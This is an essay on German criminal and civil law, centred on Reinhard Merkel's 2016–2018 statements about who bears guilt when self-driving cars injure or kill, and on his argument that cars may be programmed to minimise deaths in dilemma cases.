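# Reinhard Merkel on criminal guilt and responsibility gaps when autonomous machines cause harm

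## Merkel's statements on machines and the German law of guilt

Reinhard Merkel, a German criminal lawyer and legal philosopher, has spoken in public about who bears criminal responsibility when an autonomous machine injures or kills someone. The question is awkward in German criminal law, which punishes only for guilt (Schuld), meaning an offender's personal blameworthiness for a wrongful act. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian although no particular person chose the death or was careless about it. Writers on the subject call this a responsibility gap, because it seems someone should answer for the harm but nobody meets the conditions. The usual examples involve learning systems, which derive their behaviour from data and whose makers did not fully write or foresee that behaviour.

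Merkel held a chair of criminal law and legal philosophy at the University of Hamburg from 2000 to 2015 and sat on the German Ethics Council, a national advisory body, from 2012 to 2020, according to the entry *Merkel, Reinhard 1950-* in the criminological library catalogue KrimDok. Much of his published work concerns medicine, the neurosciences, and the relation between free will and legal guilt. He had a theory of what makes a person punishable before he spoke about cars, though he did not write it with machines in mind.

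### Three occasions, 2016 to 2018

On 21 April 2016 Merkel opened a lecture series called "Mensch:Maschine" at the Alfried Krupp Wissenschaftskolleg, an institute for advanced study in Greifswald. The announcement gives only an abstract of his lecture, *Menschen, Cyborgs und (humanoide) Roboter* (Merkel, 2016). In it he forecast that people will become more like machines as they join their brains to technology, and that machines will become more like people as they take over decisions that nobody can predict. He only raised questions about responsibility, asking what this convergence means for our concepts of autonomy and responsibility, what those words might mean for future robots, and whether people will one day have to share with robots these marks of human dignity and the power that goes with them.

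The Ethics Council's annual conference in Berlin on 21 June 2017 is a much richer source. Deutscher Ethikrat's *Autonome Systeme. Wie intelligente Maschinen uns verändern* (2017) is a verbatim transcript of the day. It includes Merkel's opening statement and his answers to the audience at a forum on self-driving cars, which he shared with Joachim Damasky of the German car industry's association. Merkel was giving his own view, not the Council's. A federal ethics commission on automated driving, led by Udo Di Fabio, had published its report the day before, and several people at the forum wanted to argue about it.

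Merkel began with six questions. When can people rely on a system that may still hand control back to the driver? When can they rely on it completely (and can the system rely on the driver to take over in time)? If machines make far fewer errors than people, does it become negligent to let a person drive? Who is criminally responsible when a mature system still injures or kills someone? What follows if nobody responsible can be found? Could the system itself be liable to punishment?

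He then spent most of his time on a different matter, the dilemma case, in which every available course of action kills or injures someone. He treated the six questions unevenly. On handing control back to the passenger, he cited a new Berkeley study which found that a passenger needs seconds to grasp a situation that someone already driving would have grasped at once, and he said the handover might prove too dangerous. He predicted that the law will probably forbid human driving within fifty years. On missing culprits, he asserted that something of substance is lost when nobody can answer for a death. He left open who is responsible and whether a machine could be punishable, though he remarked in passing that "autonomous" is a metaphor when applied to a car.

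Near the end, Merkel admitted that one speaks more bluntly in a short opening statement than one thinks, and that he had already had the audience's doubts himself. The talk may therefore not represent his settled doctrine.

Merkel returned to the Greifswald theme in a Hamburg lecture on 18 April 2018, part of a public series run by the university's philosophy department. The text on the poster, Merkel (2018), in *Humans, Cyborgs, Humanoid Robots*, is nearly a translation of the 2016 abstract, with the same questions and again no answers. The English text refers only to "independent decision-making", whereas the German also described the decisions as unpredictable. Foreseeability matters a great deal in the law of negligence, but this omission is weak evidence that Merkel changed his mind. The university lists Merkel's *Humans, Cyborgs, Humanoid Robots* in its video catalogue, so a recording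 probably exists, but no transcript has been found. Nor has a full treatise by Merkel on robot liability, or any later article or interview of his on artificial intelligence. The only evidence of what he actually asserted about machines and criminal law comes from one afternoon in 2017.

### From a swerve to a conviction

That afternoon Merkel described an accident that involved no autonomous machine. About 25 years earlier, a small animal, a hare or a fox, had run in front of a woman's car. She steered left to spare it and hit an oncoming car, severely injuring its driver. By his account, the Frankfurt Regional Court dealt with the case, and she was convicted of negligent bodily injury.

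German lawyers examine such a case in three steps, always in the same order. They ask whether the conduct meets every element of a statutory offence (Tatbestandsmäßigkeit), whether it was wrongful (Rechtswidrigkeit), and whether the person acted with guilt. If the answer to any of these questions is no, the person cannot be punished.

The offence is one of negligence (Fahrlässigkeit), which means causing a foreseeable and avoidable harm by breaching a duty of care. The Criminal Code punishes negligence only where a provision expressly says so, as it does for killing or injuring people but not for ordinary damage to property. If the woman had only dented the other car, she would not have committed a crime of negligence. She had a duty to stay in her lane. According to Merkel, the courts' rule is that a driver should grip the wheel and run over a small animal. Anyone who crosses into oncoming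 traffic can foresee a collision, and she could have avoided this one by driving straight on.

Courts measure the breach against a careful driver, a standard well above the average. Markus Maurer of the Technical University of Braunschweig asked Merkel whether automated cars need only be more reliable than the average human. Merkel said that he had first written "yes" on his notepad, then crossed it out and written that the yardstick must be someone who drives with reasonable care. But he added that if everyone drove carefully, most accidents would disappear and the machines would no longer be substantially safer. He settled for a standard somewhere in between and conceded that he could not name it on the spot. Maurer's question was about licensing machines rather than convicting people, but both are affected by the odd fact that the law already demands more care of human drivers than they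 generally take.

The first step also requires attribution (Zurechnung), which treats a harm as a particular person's doing. Carelessly causing the injury is not enough, because causation alone doesn't single anyone out. The firm that built the woman's car was also a cause of the collision, and so was the injured man, by going out that day. On the usual formula, she must have created a danger the law disapproves of, and that same danger must have resulted in the injury. Both conditions are met here. Attribution would fail, though, if the other driver had fainted a moment earlier and would have veered into her lane and suffered the same injuries anyway, because careful driving on her part would not have prevented them.

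A permitted risk (erlaubtes Risiko) is a danger the law tolerates, so that creating it is not wrongful even if someone later comes to harm. Merkel's usual example was road traffic, which at the time killed about 3,500 people a year in Germany but was lawful because the risk to each person on the road is very small. If the woman had kept to her lane at a proper speed and the other car had skidded into hers, her driving would have contributed to a serious injury, but she would have done nothing wrong. (Many textbooks deal with permitted risk under attribution, at the first step, and others place it later, but she goes unpunished either way.) When a software expert objected that nobody can prove a large program free of faults, Merkel applied the same concept, replying that nothing is absolutely safe and that some risk remains with nuclear power stations too. His proposal on how to program cars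 for dilemma cases also rests on permitted risk.

At the second step, the court looks for a justification. Conduct that fits the definition of an offence is normally wrongful, but the Criminal Code makes an exception for necessity. The exception applies when someone averts a present danger that could not be averted otherwise, and the interest they protect substantially outweighs the one they harm. The woman had no justification, because a hare's life does not outweigh a person's bodily integrity. If she had wrecked an empty parked car to avoid hitting a child, she would have acted lawfully.

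The court then considers guilt, which concerns the person rather than the act, so an act can be wrongful without its author being guilty. Suppose a boulder had crashed onto the road and would have killed the woman, and she had knowingly steered into the other car to save herself, killing its driver. The killing would be wrongful, because German law does not weigh one life against another. The law could still excuse her, because it does not generally expect people to accept their own death, though it may withhold the excuse from someone who caused the danger. A driver also lacks guilt if a severe mental disorder leaves them unable to see that an act is wrong or to act on that insight.

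Negligence also requires that this driver, with her own abilities, could have met the standard of care. Merkel conceded that most people would probably swerve for an animal, by intuition or reflex, but this does not help the woman much. German law does not count a pure reflex, such as a twitch, as an act, but it generally does count the practised movements of driving, quick as they are, because people learn them and can learn to control them. A driver who is too tired to react properly also cannot plead tiredness if she ought to have noticed it before setting off, because her fault then lies in having started the journey. Merkel told the story to make the practical point that people's intuitions at the wheel can be contrary to duty, so handing the decision back to a human driver does not always solve the problem.

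All of this serves the principle that there is no punishment without guilt. The principle has constitutional rank in Germany, where the Federal Constitutional Court derives it from human dignity and the rule of law. It also limits the sentence, which may not exceed what the offender's guilt deserves. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a monograph on German doctrine, starts from the difficulty that responsibility rests on individual guilt while the outputs of AI-driven robots are opaque and hard to foresee. According to the monograph, how far developers, manufacturers and users can be liable for negligence remains especially contested.

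### Compensation without a culprit

The injured man in the Frankfurt story also needed compensation, which under German law does not depend on guilt. Strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung) is a civil duty to pay for harm from a dangerous thing, whether or not anyone was at fault. For a motor vehicle, it falls on the keeper, roughly the person who runs it and controls its use. If the woman had borrowed the car from a brother who was at home asleep, he would have owed compensation as its keeper without being guilty of anything. Insurance is compulsory, so in practice an insurer pays.

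The two systems reach opposite results if the facts change. Suppose a well-maintained tyre bursts for no reason that anyone could have detected, and the car slides across the road into the same oncoming driver. Nobody has breached a duty of care, so there is no negligence and no conviction. The keeper is still liable, because vehicle failure is the kind of danger that keeper's liability exists to cover.

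Merkel thought that this arrangement would carry over to self-driving cars without much trouble. Users would have to take out insurance, and the insurer would pay whether or not the user was at fault. He told the conference that this was not the problem. *The Challenges of Human Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* similarly leaves the prevention of harm and the compensation of victims mainly to civil law, administrative law and soft law, though it expects some effect on criminal law. Civil law can impose liability without fault because it transfers a loss and, through premiums, spreads it over everyone who drives. A criminal conviction cannot be spread in this way, because it blames one person for one act and an insurer cannot serve a prison sentence for the policyholder.

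German courts can convict only human beings of crimes. Companies cannot commit crimes under German law, but the authorities can impose regulatory fines on them, typically when someone in a leading position has committed an offence that breached the company's duties or enriched it. These fines can be large, but they do not express the personal reproach of a criminal sentence. In *Wolfgang Wohlers/Kurt Seelmann (Hrsg.): Schuldgrundsatz*, a review of a volume on the guilt principle, Schiemann (2025) observes that there is an old dispute over whether Germany should have a criminal law for companies based on guilt.

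If the woman were driving a delivery firm's van and its brakes failed because a manager knew they were worn and sent her out anyway, prosecutors could charge the manager with negligent bodily injury, and the firm could also be fined. If the brakes had worn out because six people in three departments each assumed somebody else had checked them, the insurer would still pay, but prosecutors would have to show what one of the six had personally done wrong.

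## When no human can be convicted: makers, suppliers and users

Merkel thought that self-driving cars might cause deaths that resemble the case of the six employees and the worn brakes, where an insurer pays but the prosecutor has nobody to charge. In a short passage of the Deutscher Ethikrat transcript, he argues that the vehicle's manufacturer, the software's manufacturer, the company that supplies data over the network and perhaps a hacker may all have contributed to a death, and that prosecutors may then find nobody criminally responsible. Civil law can handle this through strict liability and insurance. But when someone has died, Merkel said, the soul of the people (he admitted that he was speaking loosely) needs a person who can answer for negligent killing, and we lose something of substance if we cannot find one.

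Merkel's claim that people want a culprit is a claim about psychology, and people sometimes want things they should not get. He did not explain why leaving this wish unmet is a loss that the law should care about. But he did restrict the claim, saying that it holds at least where human failure was certainly involved. In those cases, he said, we lose the ability to hold someone responsible for a result that does have a responsible author.

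Under this restriction, Merkel's argument applies when human failure is certain, even if the company's records show only that somebody skipped a safety test and not who it was. People often discuss this case together with one in which everyone did their job well and the car had learned to do something no careful developer could have foreseen. The phrase "at any rate" leaves open whether Merkel would also have regretted the lack of a conviction in the second case, and he did not return to the point.

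The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), where he was concerned with accidents that are nobody's fault. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can know and control what it will do. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so at some point neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, and blaming them would be unjust. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

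John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) is closer to Merkel because it starts from what people feel. When something terrible happens, people look for someone who deserves punishment. A robot is not a suitable target, and its makers may have done nothing to deserve punishment. Danaher warned that people whose wish to punish is frustrated might punish scapegoats or trust the law less. He also saw an opportunity for those who want criminal law to be less retributive. Danaher's gap can arise even if everyone behaved well, whereas Merkel's words, read strictly, describe an offender who goes unpunished.

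### A taxi, a lorry and a pedestrian

Susanne Beck, in *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* (2020), gives an example of how a prosecution might fail. A taxi driver watches a film while the car drives itself. The car's sensors do not react to a white lorry standing across the road with the sun on its tarpaulin. The car hits the lorry, bounces off and severely injures a pedestrian on the pavement. The programmer had not thought of this, and the authorities had approved the car. Suppose the pedestrian dies, and that the car had learned from data how to recognise obstacles.

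The driver is the obvious person to blame, although Merkel left users off his list. If the car only assisted its driver and needed constant supervision, the taxi driver clearly breached a duty by watching a film. Anyone could foresee a collision, and if an attentive driver would have braked in time, a court could convict the driver of negligent killing without any new theory. If the authorities had approved the car to drive without supervision and it gave no warning, the driver breached no duty. Beck adds that someone asleep in a car that performs every driving function is not driving. They could be liable only for failing to intervene, and only if they had a duty to do so.

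The keeper of the taxi would owe compensation in either case. To convict him, prosecutors would have to prove something more, for instance that he had ignored a recall notice.

The programmer's case depends first on foreseeability. Autonomous cars are certain to kill somebody eventually, so everyone who builds one would foresee a death if this general knowledge were enough, but hardly anyone would if they had to foresee a particular lorry in a particular light. Beck argues that courts will have to define foreseeability more precisely and should consider how probable, serious and specific the danger was. What is foreseeable can also change over time. In 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when the car, on Autopilot, drove into a white trailer crossing the road. After that, a developer who failed to test for pale obstacles in bright light could hardly claim that a similar crash was unforeseeable.

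Prosecutors must also show what a careful programmer would have done. Courts often look to technical standards such as ISO's, but Beck found few that covered learning systems. She also distrusts companies' internal rules, because they serve the company's interests. Merkel's standard for licensing cars, somewhere between the average driver and the careful one, does not help much here, because the court has to compare the programmer with other developers, not with drivers. A car could be far safer than people over millions of kilometres and still miss a lorry that any attentive person would see, but that would not prove the programmer careless.

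Causation is even harder to prove. The court must be convinced that proper testing would have revealed the fault and that correcting it would have saved the pedestrian. Beck points out that nobody can predict what a learning system will decide in a given situation, or establish afterwards what the decision was based on. If the experts cannot say whether another thousand hours of testing would have helped, the court has to acquit.

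Suppose the data supplier had wrongly reported that the road was clear. German law generally allows people who divide up a task to trust each other to do their parts, unless there are signs that someone is not. The supplier may have trusted the car's sensors to catch such an error, while the manufacturer trusted the data. In such a diffusion of responsibility, contributions are spread over so many people that no one's share supports a charge. Beck says this difficulty is not new, since many people also work together on other products. But the machine's contribution to the decision is new, and it makes it harder to call the result any one person's doing.

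The hacker does not really belong on Merkel's list, because someone who deliberately steers a car into a pedestrian is using it as a weapon, and the law of intentional killing applies. The police may never find the hacker, but that can happen in any killing, with or without an autonomous machine.

### The seconds before a driver can take over

Many cars fall between the two kinds of taxi, because they drive themselves but may signal the driver to take over. Since 2017 the German Road Traffic Act has allowed the driver of such a car to turn their attention away from the traffic, as long as they stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals them to or when obvious circumstances require it.

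Merkel doubted that a passenger could take over in time. Beck cites an estimate that taking over requires 6 to 26 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 80 to 360 metres. If the taxi had sounded an alarm 40 metres from the lorry, even the fastest possible human response would have come too late, and the death would not be attributable to the driver.

Beck proposes that the harder it is for a person, mentally and physically, to overrule a machine, the less the result counts as that person's doing. She argues that keeping a human in the process does not always supply someone to blame. People use these systems to make up for their own slowness and inattention, so having to watch for every mistake would defeat the purpose, and long periods of passive watching make it harder to concentrate. This is convincing for a driver who has two seconds to react, but less so for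 one who switched the system on where it was never meant to work. Damasky, the car industry's speaker at Merkel's forum, said that this had happened in the Tesla crash, though he blamed the system for allowing it.

The industry's answer was to rely less on the driver. Damasky described an Audi prototype that asks the driver to take over before it reaches a difficult motorway exit, and pulls onto the hard shoulder if nobody responds. That shifts much of the duty of care to the manufacturer, who has to build a car that stays safe when the human does nothing. The moderator, Peter Dabrock, added that people who grow up with automated cars will have little practice at driving, yet would have to take over in the most dangerous moments.

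Merkel replied with his prediction of a ban on human driving. By then, he thought, people would probably regard taking the wheel as a breach of duty in itself. Statistics alone could not establish such a breach in court today, because the state licenses human drivers and accepts the ordinary risk they create, and an average is weak evidence of how a particular person drove. If the law did change, the taxi driver who switched the system off and drove into someone might be negligent simply for taking the wheel.

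### What manufacturers owe after the sale

Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, are more confident than Beck that existing law can hold the people behind the machine liable. They argue that a learning robot's unpredictability is a reason to take more care, not an excuse. A zoo manager who lets a tiger out cannot plead that tigers are wild animals, since that is why the manager had to keep the cage shut.

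They derive this standard of care from German product liability law, much of which courts have carried over into criminal law. A manufacturer must test the product and meet the current state of science and technology before selling it. Afterwards it must follow customers' reports and respond, if necessary by issuing a warning, recalling the product or taking it off the market. Managers who fail to act can be guilty of negligent killing, or even of intentional killing if they knew the risk.

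These duties can overcome some of the problems of proof. The leading case, as Gless and colleagues note, is the leather spray decision of 1990, in which the Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions of managers who had jointly decided against a recall after users of the spray fell ill. Nobody had identified the harmful ingredient, and no manager could have ordered the recall alone, but the court rejected both points as defences. Merkel did not mention this case, and it weakens the suggestion that a prosecution must fail when there are many contributors.

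Gunter Lassmann, a software safety expert in Merkel's audience, observed that a human driver's accident is a single event, whereas a software fault is present in every copy of the program. He meant this as a warning about safety statistics, but it also means that the first death puts the manufacturer on notice about the whole fleet. If the company investigates, finds nothing and leaves the cars on the road, a second death involving a white lorry will be much easier to prosecute.

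Gless and colleagues accept that the first pedestrian's family may still see nobody convicted. They argue that if manufacturers could not avoid punishment even with the greatest care, manufacturers would stop selling robots and the public would lose the benefits. Gless and colleagues would therefore limit the duty of care to the best available knowledge and technology, and treat the remaining harm as a risk that society has accepted. They would be stricter with robots of little social value, such as toys.

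Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer at Würzburg, reaches a similar conclusion from a real accident near Aschaffenburg in 2012. A driver had a stroke at the wheel, and the lane-keeping assistant kept the car on the road into a small town, where the car killed a woman and her child. Hilgendorf thinks that manufacturers can foresee harm of this general kind, so they must do what they reasonably can to prevent it and keep improving the system as they learn from its use. If they do, he regards the remaining danger as a permitted risk. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, which began as a doctoral thesis under Hilgendorf, examines whether permitted risk can leave nobody liable.

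One could close the gap by treating the sale of a learning robot as itself negligent. *The Challenges of Human Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* suggests that this may be reasonable while such robots are new, but favors strict licensing and civil compensation in the long run.

### Whether the public needs a culprit

A survey experiment published in 2023 bears on Merkel's claim about the soul of the people. In December 2018, 799 students at a Swiss university each read four short cases and marked whom they considered criminally responsible, choosing one or more parties or nobody. In one case, a train derailed and killed five people. In another, a pregnant woman died after a hospital misjudged how urgently she needed care. The researchers varied the role of technology from no role, to assisting a person, to taking control, to taking control and also learning.

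Few students held nobody responsible. The share was 6.2% when the system only assisted, 10.1% when it was in control and 12.2% when it could also learn. But the parties they blamed changed with the system's role. The share who held the user responsible fell from 80.5% when the system assisted to 26.8% when it was in control, and in the latter case 48.4% blamed the software company. At most 7.2% blamed the machine.

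Merkel was probably right that people look for someone to blame. These students went further than he did, often naming a party even though the case described no obvious mistake by it, as Danaher feared people would. They also often chose companies, which German courts cannot convict of crimes. The evidence is limited because the average student was 20, a list of suspects invites people to tick one, and some students may not have distinguished punishment from compensation. The experiment also did not measure whether people lose trust in the law when a trial ends without a conviction, which is the claim Merkel's argument most depends on.

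Perhaps people should learn to accept that some deaths have no culprit. When a tree falls on a walker, people don't look for someone to prosecute, and Gless and colleagues expect that self-driving cars may one day be an equally normal risk. Fateh-Moghadam (2019), in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht*, helps explain why this is difficult to accept. People regard harm from natural causes as misfortune, and only harm that someone brought about as a possible wrong. Learning machines blur this distinction. The car that killed the pedestrian was built by a company for profit and seemed to choose its path, so its victims will not easily see the harm as a misfortune.

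Beck gives another reason not to leave such deaths to civil law. Compensation may not fully make up for the wrong done to the victim, and neither it nor better regulation will necessarily restore public trust that the rules still apply. A criminal conviction expresses a community's norms more forcefully than a civil judgment can.

That reply is strong when somebody skipped the safety test, because they broke a rule and nobody has told them so. It does not work for a blameless accident, where nobody broke a rule. A conviction would then have no rule to reaffirm and would punish someone without guilt. Merkel therefore seems right to restrict his argument to cases where a human certainly failed, but the restriction makes it narrower than it sounds. If a learning system is opaque, investigators may be unable to tell whether anyone failed, and then his condition is not met.

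### Changes to the law

The civil law that Merkel relied on has become more favourable to victims. A 2024 EU directive on defective products makes clear that software counts as a product, and that a product's ability to keep learning after sale matters when a court decides whether it was defective. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the rules, which apply to products put on the market after that date. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Criminal courts cannot use the directive's presumptions, because they must give the accused the benefit of the doubt, so the reform will make it easier for families to win compensation but not for prosecutors to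 prove guilt.

Ibold's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht* (2024) examines the problem of many contributors and a possible new offence of endangering people with AI products. Such an offence punishes creating a danger, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a particular careless act caused a death, though they would still have to find the person who acted carelessly.

Another option is to punish companies. Thomas Weigend, who co-wrote the 2016 article, has since considered making corporations criminally liable for harm done by their robots, but only if people acting for the company were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling them. Switzerland already has a rule that fits the skipped safety test. If someone commits an offence in the course of a company's business, and poor organisation makes it impossible to trace the act to an individual, the court can fine the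 company up to five million francs. In the case Merkel described, the family would see the company convicted, but not the person who skipped the test.

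## Programming a car to minimise deaths: Merkel's argument from permitted risk

Merkel spent most of his 2017 talk on a case in which a self-driving car works exactly as its makers intended and kills one person because it would otherwise have killed four. Better tests and prompt recalls can prevent deaths that result from somebody's mistake, but this death does not result from one.

In the Deutscher Ethikrat transcript, Merkel begins with a story he tells his criminal law students. A switchman in a signal tower sees a runaway locomotive heading for a track where ten people are working with pneumatic drills and ear protectors. They will be dead in thirty seconds. He can send the locomotive down another track, where a man is napping with his legs across the rail. The man would lose his legs but live. More than 90% of the students vote for switching. Merkel then changes one detail, so that each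 student is the man asleep on the track, and about 20% still vote for switching.

Merkel concludes that the switchman must leave the points alone. He agrees that one man losing his legs is a better outcome than ten deaths, but he does not think this settles the matter. The sleeping man threatens nobody and has no duty to give up his legs for strangers, so nobody may take them. The argument depends on this claim about duty and gets little support from the students' votes, since people who imagined themselves as the workers would presumably vote to switch.

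German criminal law reaches the same result when there are lives on both sides. In an early version of the trolley problem, published by Hans Welzel in 1951, a switchman diverts a goods wagon away from a passenger train and kills three workers. Liane Wörner's *Der Weichensteller 4.0* sets out the usual analysis. The switchman has intentionally killed three people, and necessity does not justify this because the law does not count fifty lives as worth more than three. Most lawyers would still excuse him, on an unwritten ground for people in a hopeless and tragic situation, so he acts wrongfully but goes unpunished.

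Hilgendorf (2017) brought together four papers on dilemma cases in *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* a few months before Merkel spoke. In one of them, Jan Joerden concludes that because the switching is wrongful, a passer-by with a rifle could lawfully shoot the switchman to save the workers.

### The same choice, months earlier

Merkel argues that we may let manufacturers program a car to do what the switchman may not. When an engineer writes the program, an accident is a remote possibility, and nobody knows who would be in it. The law often tolerates such remote dangers as permitted risks. When the accident happens, Merkel argues, nobody makes a decision, because the car only carries out a program written months earlier. Unlike the switchman, who injures a particular man, the engineer creates a small risk for a great many people.

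Merkel required that nobody be able to identify the victims in advance, by "face and name" as he put it in English, and that the risk be very low. Dabrock asked how a risk could be low if at least one person was sure to die. Merkel answered that he meant the risk of getting into such a situation at all. He had never faced one, and neither had Damasky in 1.4 million kilometres of driving. Stephan Giesler of the car supplier Continental objected that human drivers are too slow to notice a dilemma, so a faster machine will meet more of them. He may well be right, but recognising more dilemmas does not in itself make a car cause more deaths.

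Merkel compared the program with holiday traffic. Before any summer weekend, we know fairly well how many people will die on the motorways (he used an invented figure of 3.7 as an illustration). If we knew the name of one of them, he said, the state would have to ban traffic for the weekend. Because we don't know who will die, and each driver's own risk is tiny, we let everyone drive.

The comparison supports Merkel less than it seems to, because nobody steers towards the people who die on a holiday weekend, while the program he defended would steer a car at someone. Hilgendorf remarks that a collision-avoidance system can look like an attack system to the person it hits.

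Merkel also conceded that permitted risks do not come from calculation alone. If an engineer had promised the imperial government of 130 years ago the freedom of the motor car in exchange for 3,500 deaths a year, the ministers would have chased him from the room. Motor traffic became legitimate gradually, and now we cannot give it up. This history is plausible but awkward for his thesis, because nobody has yet had time to get used to cars that select whom to hit. Merkel answered by treating the new risk as part of the general risk of road traffic, which society accepted long ago. Susanne Beck, in her paper for Hilgendorf's volume, thought that society still had to work out what risk it would permit for fully autonomous cars.

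### What the program may count

Merkel holds that a car choosing between people may consider only their number. It must not spare a 20-year-old mother by killing a 90-year-old man, or rank people by status or any other personal quality. It must damage property or run over animals rather than harm a person. The driver must have no say, because a person who can still intervene is in the switchman's position and may not sacrifice one person to save many.

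Dabrock asked whether owners might choose their own settings, as they do on a phone, so that a dog lover's car would protect dogs. Merkel replied that the legislature must set the rules, not the manufacturer or the programmer. In his view, the rarity of such accidents does not excuse it from doing so. He also thought that if the legislature allows programs that minimise harm, it must also require cars to hit the one person rather than the four.

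He made one concession that fits badly with this. Giesler asked who would buy a car that would kill its owner to save two pedestrians. Merkel said that one could not rule this out completely, but that a program could reduce the danger to the occupant to an absolute minimum, since otherwise nobody would buy the car. A program that spares one occupant and kills two pedestrians does not minimise deaths in that accident. One could defend it by arguing that more people will die if safe cars stay unsold, but that argument appeals to outcomes, and Merkel had just called utilitarianism fairly hopeless as a basis for morality.

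### Who gains from the program

The following example is not Merkel's. Suppose five people use the same road, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that a car will one day have to hit either four of them, who are standing together, or the fifth, who is standing alone. Each of the five is equally likely to be the one alone. If the accident happens, each person's chance of dying is 4/5 if the car is programmed to hit the group and 1/5 if it is programmed to hit the single person. Programming it to hit the single person therefore lowers each person's overall risk from 0.8 to 0.2 in a million, so all five, including the one it would kill, would have reason to want the car programmed that way.

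This depends on everyone's having the same chance of standing in the group. Call a person's chance of being in the larger group p. That person's risk is p if the car hits the group and 1 − p if it spares the group, so they gain only if p is more than one half. Now suppose that four of the five always share a car and the fifth always walks. The car can either hit a wall, killing the four passengers, or swerve and kill the walker. If the program minimises deaths, the passengers' risk in such an accident falls from 1 to 0 and the walker's rises from 0 to 1. The average over all five still falls from 4/5 to 1/5, but the walker bears the whole cost. (A lone driver who regularly passes crowds of pedestrians is badly off in the same way, which was Giesler's worry.)

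Merkel's conditions do not exclude this case, because the manufacturer does not know who the walker is and the accident is still very unlikely. Merkel could reply that walkers benefit from automated traffic as a whole, since he assumed that it would prevent 90% of the accidents that people cause. But the walker could get nearly all of that benefit from cars that brake and stay in their lane. Merkel therefore needs either to add the condition that the program lowers everyone's risk or to explain why the walker should accept a danger that benefits only others.

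### The ban on offsetting victims

The federal ethics commission had come close to that further condition. The ninth of the twenty rules in its report deals with unavoidable accidents. It forbids ranking people by personal features such as age or sex, and it forbids offsetting victims against one another, but it allows that a general program to reduce the number of injured people may be defensible. It also states that people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who do not. In its explanation, the commission suggested that minimising victims could be compatible with human dignity if it lowered every road user's risk equally, because it would then have been in the interest even of those who later died. The commission admitted that its members had not fully agreed.

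Merkel complained that the commission had been too tentative. Werner Damm, who had sat in its working group on the subject, replied that Merkel had left out the sentence against offsetting victims, which flatly contradicted Merkel's view. Damm also objected on practical grounds that people who knew how the algorithm worked would hurry across the road to avoid being its victims. He argued that the car should therefore keep to its calculated path, which everyone outside can anticipate.

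Merkel did not answer the practical objection. He called the sentence vague and doubted that it covered a program written months earlier. He agreed that nobody may offset lives against each other at the moment of the accident, and he accepted the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 decision on the Aviation Security Act, under which the state may not shoot down an airliner with 150 passengers to save 2,500 people on the ground. But if Damm meant to extend the ban to programming, Merkel considered the rule morally wrong. He argued that we would have to admit we had chosen not to save lives we could have saved, merely because we did not want to allow machines what we forbid people.

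The aviation case is harder for Merkel than he allowed. Parliament passed that act before any such hijacking had occurred in Germany, when nobody could name the future passengers and each air traveller's risk of being on a hijacked plane was minute. Both of his conditions were met, yet the court still struck the power down. He can distinguish the case only by saying that a minister would have had to give an order against a particular aircraft, whereas nobody gives the car an order. So his argument depends less on the two conditions than on the claim that nobody decides anything during the accident. That would also be true of an air-defence battery that fired automatically under a rule written in advance, and few people would find it less objectionable than the minister's order.

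Lassmann's point that every copy of a program shares its faults matters for Merkel's condition that the risk be very low. Suppose each of a million cars has an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody in a given year. That makes about one death a year. A shared fault with a 1% chance of appearing in a given year and killing 100 people produces the same average. Merkel's reply that some risk always remains applies equally to both cases. But a manufacturer can learn much about the scattered accidents from years of safe driving, and very little about a shared fault that has not yet appeared. Lassmann added that no test can prove a large program correct. A manufacturer may therefore be unable to show that the risk is as low as Merkel's argument requires.

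### Whether Hilgendorf agrees

Merkel told Damm that Hilgendorf, who had also served on the commission, probably saw things more as Merkel did. Hilgendorf's paper only partly supports this guess.

Hilgendorf does apply permitted risk to manufacturers here, as in the Aschaffenburg case. He compares collision-avoidance systems to airbags and seat belts, which occasionally kill someone although nobody blames their makers. He also agrees that the number of deaths matters. To tease those who deny this, he imagines an algorithm that kills as few people as possible south of the river Main and as many as possible north of it. Anyone who believed that one death is as bad as many would have no grounds to object to it.

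But Hilgendorf would count lives only among people who are already in the same danger. Suppose three children run in front of a car that cannot stop. If it goes straight on it will hit all three, if it turns right two, and if it turns left one. Hilgendorf would have it turn left. Now suppose three injured people are lying in the road and a fourth has dragged himself to the verge. Hilgendorf would not let the car swerve into the fourth, because that would redistribute the chances of survival at the expense of someone who was safe. Merkel's example of four against one does not distinguish between these situations, and his argument would permit the swerve in both. Hilgendorf therefore disagrees with the more controversial of Merkel's claims.

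The distinction is weaker than it looks. Hilgendorf also discusses a pilot who must steer a doomed plane toward thinly populated country rather than a town. While the plane is still far away, Hilgendorf treats everyone on the ground as equally endangered. Merkel could say the same of a car whose accident is still months away.

They also disagree about the legal position of the person the car hits. Merkel said carrying out the program is permissible. Hilgendorf holds that killing an innocent person is always wrongful, even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong in building the car, and that the victim may dodge or fight back. Joerden would let a father defend his child against the car. Merkel did not say whether the father would have to stand by.

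### The programmer at the desk

Merkel did not spell out what his thesis means for guilt, but it implies that a programmer who keeps within a permitted risk has done no wrong, so a court never reaches the question of guilt. A prosecutor might charge intentional killing, since the programmer knows that the program will probably kill somebody some day. Hilgendorf rejects this because the programmer does not know when, where or whom it will kill.

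Wörner contends that the argument from permitted risk fails. If she is right, the programmer is in a worse position than the switchman. In her view the programmer still faces the switchman's dilemma, and a program that favours the occupants cannot be justified. The programmer also cannot plead the switchman's excuse, which exists for people who must choose in an emergency, because the programmer chooses in advance. The argument from permitted risk relied on that same distance in time to make the choice innocent. Wörner says that anyone unhappy with this result has to reopen the basic questions of legal theory and cannot just adjust the doctrine.

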